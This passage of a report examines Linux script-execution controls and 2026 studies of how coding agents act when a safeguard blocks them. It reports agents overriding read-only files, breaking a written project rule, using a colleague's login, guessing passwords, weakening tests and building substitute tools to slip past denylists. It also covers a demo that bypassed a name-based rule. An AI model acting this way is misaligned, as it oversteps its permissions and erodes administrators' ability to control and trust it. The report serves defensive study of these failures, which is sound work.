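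The kernel documentation recommends that combination (restricted files but free typing) against malicious scripts run by users who are trusted "and not fooled". An agent is a doubtful fit for that description because a web page or project file can mislead it. The strictest combination is better suited to an agent that has a fixed set of tools and no shell.

### Which interpreters make the check?

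The kernel can't force an interpreter to request a check on the code it runs. According to the Linux kernel documentation on IPE, existing interpreters don't gain support automatically, because their developers have to add the request. In a July 2024 discussion of the kernel patch, a participant agreed that the check isn't effective if the system allows even one Python interpreter that doesn't use it.

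Interpreters appear to be slow to adopt these checks. *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability secure bits*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, reports an open issue for Perl and no progress found on any other interpreter, but notes that the search might have missed some. One person replied that adding such checks to the standard version of Python wasn't "on the table currently", because users would expect complete protection and the project didn't have the staff to promise it. They suggested using Python's audit hooks instead, which let an organisation build its own version of Python with additional checks. Salaün links to a trial version of Python that did this for an earlier version of the kernel patch.

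Older evidence suggests that the idea can work. CLIP OS, a hardened Linux system, used the original form of the check for more than a decade, with modified versions of Bash, Perl, Python and Java. But its developers controlled the whole system. An ordinary distribution would need changes in many separate projects, and users could still install an interpreter that lacked them.

The supporting software is also incomplete. The Linux distribution openEuler added the check to its own kernel (*Script execution control*). But in June 2026, Soss was still proposing to add a standard function for the underlying call to musl, a small C library (*add execveat syscall wrapper*, 2026). The more common glibc has had one since 2021.

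Florian Weimer (2024) expected that the dynamic linker, which loads a program's libraries, would also have to make the check for everything it loads. But some distributions no longer mark most shared libraries as executable, so a strict check could reject legitimate ones. ChromeOS has its own test, which refuses libraries from disks where execution is turned off. Salaün points out that this test isn't reported to the kernel, so the kernel applies no other security rules and records nothing in the audit log.

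fapolicyd, the Linux allowlisting service, doesn't depend on the interpreter's cooperation. It can check a file when any program opens it, and its rules can use the file's type. An administrator can therefore stop Python from opening an untrusted file that fapolicyd recognises as a script. The drawback is that opening a script to edit it looks much like opening it to run it, so a strict rule can interfere with both.

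### What changes when an agent writes the scripts

Salaün's patches are meant to make it harder for an attacker to get untrusted code running. Salaün says script control can't help once an attacker already has malicious code running. But for a coding agent, running code that nobody has reviewed is often part of the task. For example, the agent may write a script to count the rows in a file, run it once and delete it.

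Approving such scripts one by one is as impractical as approving every newly compiled program. Before coding agents were common, Salaün, commenting on the Linux news site LWN as l0kod (2020) in *O_MAYEXEC*, wrote that such restrictions don't make sense on every system, "especially developers' ones". The check is better suited to servers that run the finished software, where scripts should change only when someone installs a new release.

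On the agent's own machine, limits on effects are more useful, and they cover scripts as well as compiled programs. If the agent's processes may reach only two servers, that limit also applies to a downloaded library or a line of typed code. This is why ActPlane, which follows an agent's processes in the kernel, outperformed text rules by the most when the forbidden action happened inside a subprocess.

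Limits on privileges work the same way. A script that an agent runs from an ordinary account can't replace a system program unless it exploits a flaw in the system or its permissions. If the agent has administrator rights, the same script may be able to change the rules themselves.

Effect controls can't distinguish a harmless request to a permitted server from one that sends it the user's private notes. They also have to cover the process that produces the effect. If the agent can ask a background service to download a file, that service makes the connection, and it may have wider permissions than the agent. The administrator therefore has to limit which services the agent can contact and what it can ask them to do.

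### Are identity rules then pointless?

A list of approved programs provides little security if an agent can do almost anything through an approved interpreter. For example, a coding agent with Python, a shell and open network access can download files even if `fetch` is banned. The agent may still infer from the ban that the administrator doesn't want it to download files.

The argument is much weaker for agents with narrower jobs. An agent that updates spreadsheets may need only one application. If the allowlist leaves out interpreters and compilers, and the application can't run macros, the agent has far fewer ways to run other code. The application's flaws and side features remain, but an administrator can study one application much more thoroughly than a developer's whole machine.

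Interpreter checks also depend on identity rules. Requiring Python to check scripts with the kernel achieves little if the agent can bring in a version that skips the check. Something, such as an allowlist, must limit the machine to interpreters that perform it. Effect controls similarly depend on identity rules when a trusted program needs wider access than the agent has. SELinux, for example, uses the program's label to determine whether the program may enter a domain with that access.

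Identity rules also produce records. An IPE log entry includes the process, the file's path if there is one, and the rule that led to the decision. Sedgewick and colleagues describe how an organisation that finds a malicious file on one computer can use the file's hash to search its other computers for copies. A blocked attempt to run `fetch` can alert an administrator, who can then review what else the agent did.

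These records are less informative when the agent uses an approved interpreter. An entry for Python may show only that Python started, which happens constantly on a developer's machine. If Python made the executability check with both securebits off, the security modules could also record which script files would have failed it, without interrupting the agent. That record would still omit code typed directly into Python, so the administrator would also need the harness's log of commands and a log of network connections.

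## What do agents do when a program or action is blocked?

When the kernel refuses to run a program such as `fetch`, the agent can stop and report the problem, try again, or find another way to do the job. A log entry recording the refusal therefore shows only that the rule worked once. Several 2026 studies measured how agents respond, but mostly to limits on files, networks and privileges rather than to identity rules.

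### Stopping, repeating and finding another way

If a blocked agent stops, the rule holds, but the task stays unfinished unless somebody helps. Repeating the same command doesn't get around an identity rule either, because the file still has the same key. Retrying a blocked command wastes time and money, though retrying makes sense after a temporary fault such as a dropped connection. The agent can get around the rule only by trying something else, such as a different program or a file that behaves like `fetch` but has another key.

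Sometimes the people who set up an agent want it to look for another way to do its task when an action is blocked. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, treats refusals as a normal part of an agent's work. An agent can be instructed to ask the user for the missing permission, suggest an approach that doesn't need the forbidden resource, or retry until the permission is granted. The paper describes the first two as the safest, provided the user grants permissions by hand.

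A workaround alone doesn't show that an agent meant to defeat a rule. Suppose the agent can't run `fetch` and downloads the file with a Python library. The agent has done nothing wrong if the administrator banned `fetch` because of a security flaw, but it has defeated the purpose of the ban if the administrator wanted to prevent downloads. The agent sees the same refusal in both cases. A workaround is harder to excuse if the agent has read a rule against it.

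Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish overeagerness from sabotage. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than a reasonable user would expect, while an agent engaged in sabotage works towards a different goal. Both may break the same rule, but a clear instruction or an easy way to ask for help may be enough for an overeager agent and would probably do little against sabotage.

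### How 12 agents responded to stricter limits

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) introduced Boundary-Bench, a test of how security restrictions affect coding agents. They paired 12 models with harnesses and gave each pair the 89 command-line tasks from an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each pair tried every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 trials.

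At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network connection and writable files. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user and couldn't switch to an administrator account. The third and strictest level also restricted the network to 205 domains, made most of the filesystem read-only and blocked further ways for programs to gain privileges. The operating system enforced these limits, and agents learned of them only from ordinary error messages.

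Strict limits can make a task impossible, so the researchers checked whether every task could still be solved under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks, and they wrote new solutions within the limits for another 32. The other seven had no permitted solution, usually because the task required writing to a directory that was now read-only. The table shows how trials of the 82 solvable tasks ended.

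| Policy level | Success | Wrong solution | Timeout | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest policy | 65.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

Of the failures that the strictest policy added, about 59% were timeouts and about 37% were wrong solutions. Agents hardly ever gave up sooner. Even when they succeeded, they used 26% more tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) than in successful unrestricted trials of the same task.

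The "early stop" figure counts only failed trials that were among the shortest tenth for their task. If an agent worked for a while, met a block and honestly reported that it couldn't continue, the trial would normally count as a wrong solution. The figures therefore show that agents rarely gave up quickly, but not how many eventually stopped because of a refusal and explained why.

The pairs responded quite differently. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least under the strictest policy, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. The harness may explain some of these differences. When the researchers swapped the harnesses of GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, both models solved fewer tasks at every policy level, but Grok still cost more than Luna.

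Success fell mostly on the 32 tasks for which the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, from 70.3% to 54.5%, compared with a drop from 73.8% to 71.8% on the other 50. An organisation could therefore estimate in advance which jobs a new restriction will disrupt by checking whether the usual way of doing each job would still work.

### How often did the agents meet a block, and how often did they retry?

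Davidovich and colleagues had complete evidence for 2,051 trials under the strictest policy. The agent met at least one block in 675 of these, about a third. Network refusals occurred in 500 trials, privilege refusals in 283 and file-write refusals in 158. Some trials had more than one kind.

Repetition depended heavily on the kind of refusal. Trials with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, and about 62% of all network refusals came from repeat attempts to reach a destination the policy had already blocked in the same trial. One trial had 86 such repeats for a single destination. But the agent may not have decided to make these attempts, because software such as package installers often retries failed connections automatically. The researchers couldn't separate automatic retries from deliberate ones.

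Errors that looked final, such as "Read-only file system" and "Operation not permitted", led to no repeats. Identity rules usually return errors of this kind, so an agent that can't run `fetch` may be unlikely to keep trying the same file. This doesn't show whether it will try a different file.

Trials with a block also failed more often. Among the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, agents succeeded in 66.2% of trials without a block and 46.7% of trials with one. The blocks didn't necessarily cause the difference, since harder tasks may lead to both more blocks and more failures. And an agent that guesses the policy and avoids forbidden actions from the start leaves no record of a block.

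### Building a new tool

To find out where the extra cost came from, the researchers reran one pair, GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex, on two tasks. They ran each task 100 times without restrictions and 100 times under the strictest policy, then read the records of all 200 restricted runs.

In the first task, compiling the C compiler CompCert, the success rate stayed at 84%, but the median cost per run was 2.9 times as high. In the second, which involved the machine-learning program Caffe, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. Building workarounds accounted for 97% of the added cost. When its first approach failed, the agent typically compiled the tools it needed from source code or found substitute data.

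These workarounds don't show that the agents intended to defeat the policy. The researchers' own solutions for the 32 difficult tasks often used similar ones, such as installing a tool in the agent's workspace when the system directories were read-only. The policy allowed that, and a user would probably have been pleased with the result.

The same habit could still defeat an identity denylist. If an agent responds to a ban on `fetch` by compiling a similar program, the denylist usually won't include the new file's path, hash or label.

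This evidence about identity rules is indirect, because Boundary-Bench's policies restricted the network, files and privileges, and none banned a program by path, hash or label. The close reading also covered only one model and harness on two tasks, both involving building or installing complicated software. An agent that needs a simple download would probably use another installed program before compiling its own.

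In March 2026, Di Donato of Ona reported on a demonstration for the company that sells Veto. In it, an agent told to find a way got past a rule that identified a program by name. A rule that used the file's hash stopped renamed and copied files, but it did not block every route.

### When only outside help will solve the problem

Boundary-Bench mostly rewards an agent for continuing, because 82 of its 89 tasks have a permitted solution. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies situations where continuing is usually a mistake. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes software repairs that an agent could normally make and adds a fault to the environment. Some faults clear after a retry, but others, such as a source folder the agent has no permission to change, need outside help.

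For each lasting fault, the researchers defined the point at which an agent has seen enough to know that it is stuck. With the locked folder, that point comes when a write has failed and the agent has either seen who owns the folder or failed to change its permissions. This let the researchers count what the agent did afterwards. Each run had a limit of 80 steps, and an agent could end it honestly by reporting that it hadn't verified its work.

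When a fault required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after about seven or eight steps on average. Yet 33.5% of runs continued until the limit. In 3.8% of runs, the agent made at least one request that the researchers classed as unsafe, such as guessing a password, reading protected credentials or weakening an existing test. Requests counted even if the system refused them. In all of these runs, the agent made an unsafe request after it had enough evidence to stop.

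The next table separates persistence from unsafe behaviour. The column for exact repeats covers only one fault, the loss of the environment where the agent runs commands. The other columns cover all six faults that needed outside help.

| Model | Average further calls after enough evidence | Runs that reached the limit | Further calls that were exact repeats | Runs with an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
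| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 31.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 73.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 79.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Haiku and Kimi were extremely persistent, but after losing the environment Kimi mostly repeated earlier calls, while Haiku kept changing them. A changed call isn't always a new strategy, because even a small difference in the text counts as a change. Haiku reached the limit in nine runs out of ten but rarely made an unsafe request. GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped before the limit but made unsafe requests in 22 of its 543 runs. An administrator therefore can't use the length of a run to judge whether an agent is likely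 to break a rule.

The researchers then made an easy change to the harness. They gave the agents a tool for asking a person for help and told them to use it for faults they couldn't fix. Among the runs they could compare directly, the share that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The second drop may be partly because shorter runs leave less time for unsafe requests.

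Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool to ask for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. In a separate test, the researchers added a monitor to the harness to remind the model to review its options after a telling pattern of errors. The model then asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%. After it asked, the researchers removed the fault and let it continue, and its rate of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

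Making it easier for an agent to stop can also make it stop too soon. When the environment failed only twice and then recovered, agents with the new tool asked for help in 10 of 816 runs and left the repair undone. According to a language model's ratings, nearly all requests for help identified the obstacle, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done.

Under an identity rule, such a tool could let the agent ask an administrator to approve `fetch` or suggest an approved program. It would also give the administrator a reason to reconsider a rule that blocks useful work by mistake.

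### Does a clear written rule change the response?

Lim and Neo tested how three models responded to a read-only file, with and without a written rule. They started from 100 real coding sessions, each cut off partway, so the model under test saw a realistic history. From there, another model wrote the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands, which didn't run on a real machine. To finish its task, the model under test had to change a file that turned out to be read-only.

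Without a written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, as judged by a language model. A person checked ten of the cases, reached a verdict on eight, and agreed with the model on all eight.

A read-only setting can be a mistake or a deliberate ban, and developers often correct such settings themselves. So the researchers repeated the test with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek completely stopped overriding the setting, which suggests that they had previously treated it as a fault to repair. Kimi still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project", then added, "I need to work around it." In another, it broke the rule, reread it and then left the protected file alone.

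The same models behaved differently when the available workaround was a colleague's login. After the system rejected their own login, they used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. However, in some sessions the agent had no chance to find the colleague's login, so the rate among agents that found it may be higher.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found far fewer attempts to cross a boundary in a small study with a plan published in advance. Three coding agents worked on tasks where a tempting but forbidden option was available. In one set of tasks, a web service refused a request while the project's documentation described an older route marked "do not use". Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts and placed a filter in front of the service to block forbidden requests.

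An agent tried to cross the boundary in five of the 90 runs behind this filter. All five involved OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the filter blocked every request. Three of the five runs had no file of written rules and two had one, which is far too few to show whether the file helped. In another 45 runs, Dhuri removed the filter and replaced the rules with a neutral file of the same length. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of those runs, although the service refused three of them.

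The gap between 5 in 90 and roughly 9 in 10 may come partly from what the agents could see, because "Do not use" is a plain prohibition, while a read-only file can look like a wrong setting. But the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so neither figure is a general rate for blocked agents.

Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable substitute for such tests. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) first showed models a proposed action and asked how they would respond, then gave them similar tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when doing the work itself, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models followed explicitly stated rules almost perfectly in separate tests, so unclear permissions seem to be the main problem. The paper also cites AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority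 in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they had asked the user first.

Clear rules and explanations seem to help many agents, as explained refusals did in the ActPlane test, but Kimi's 13 sessions show that a written rule isn't enough for every model. Newer models may also behave better. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, citing the model's system card, reports that Astra made no attempts to circumvent Auto-Review, a safeguard in Codex, compared with a rate of 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly less likely to take misaligned actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Both results come from OpenAI, and the first concerns a single safeguard, so they don't establish how Astra would respond to a ban on a program such as `fetch`.
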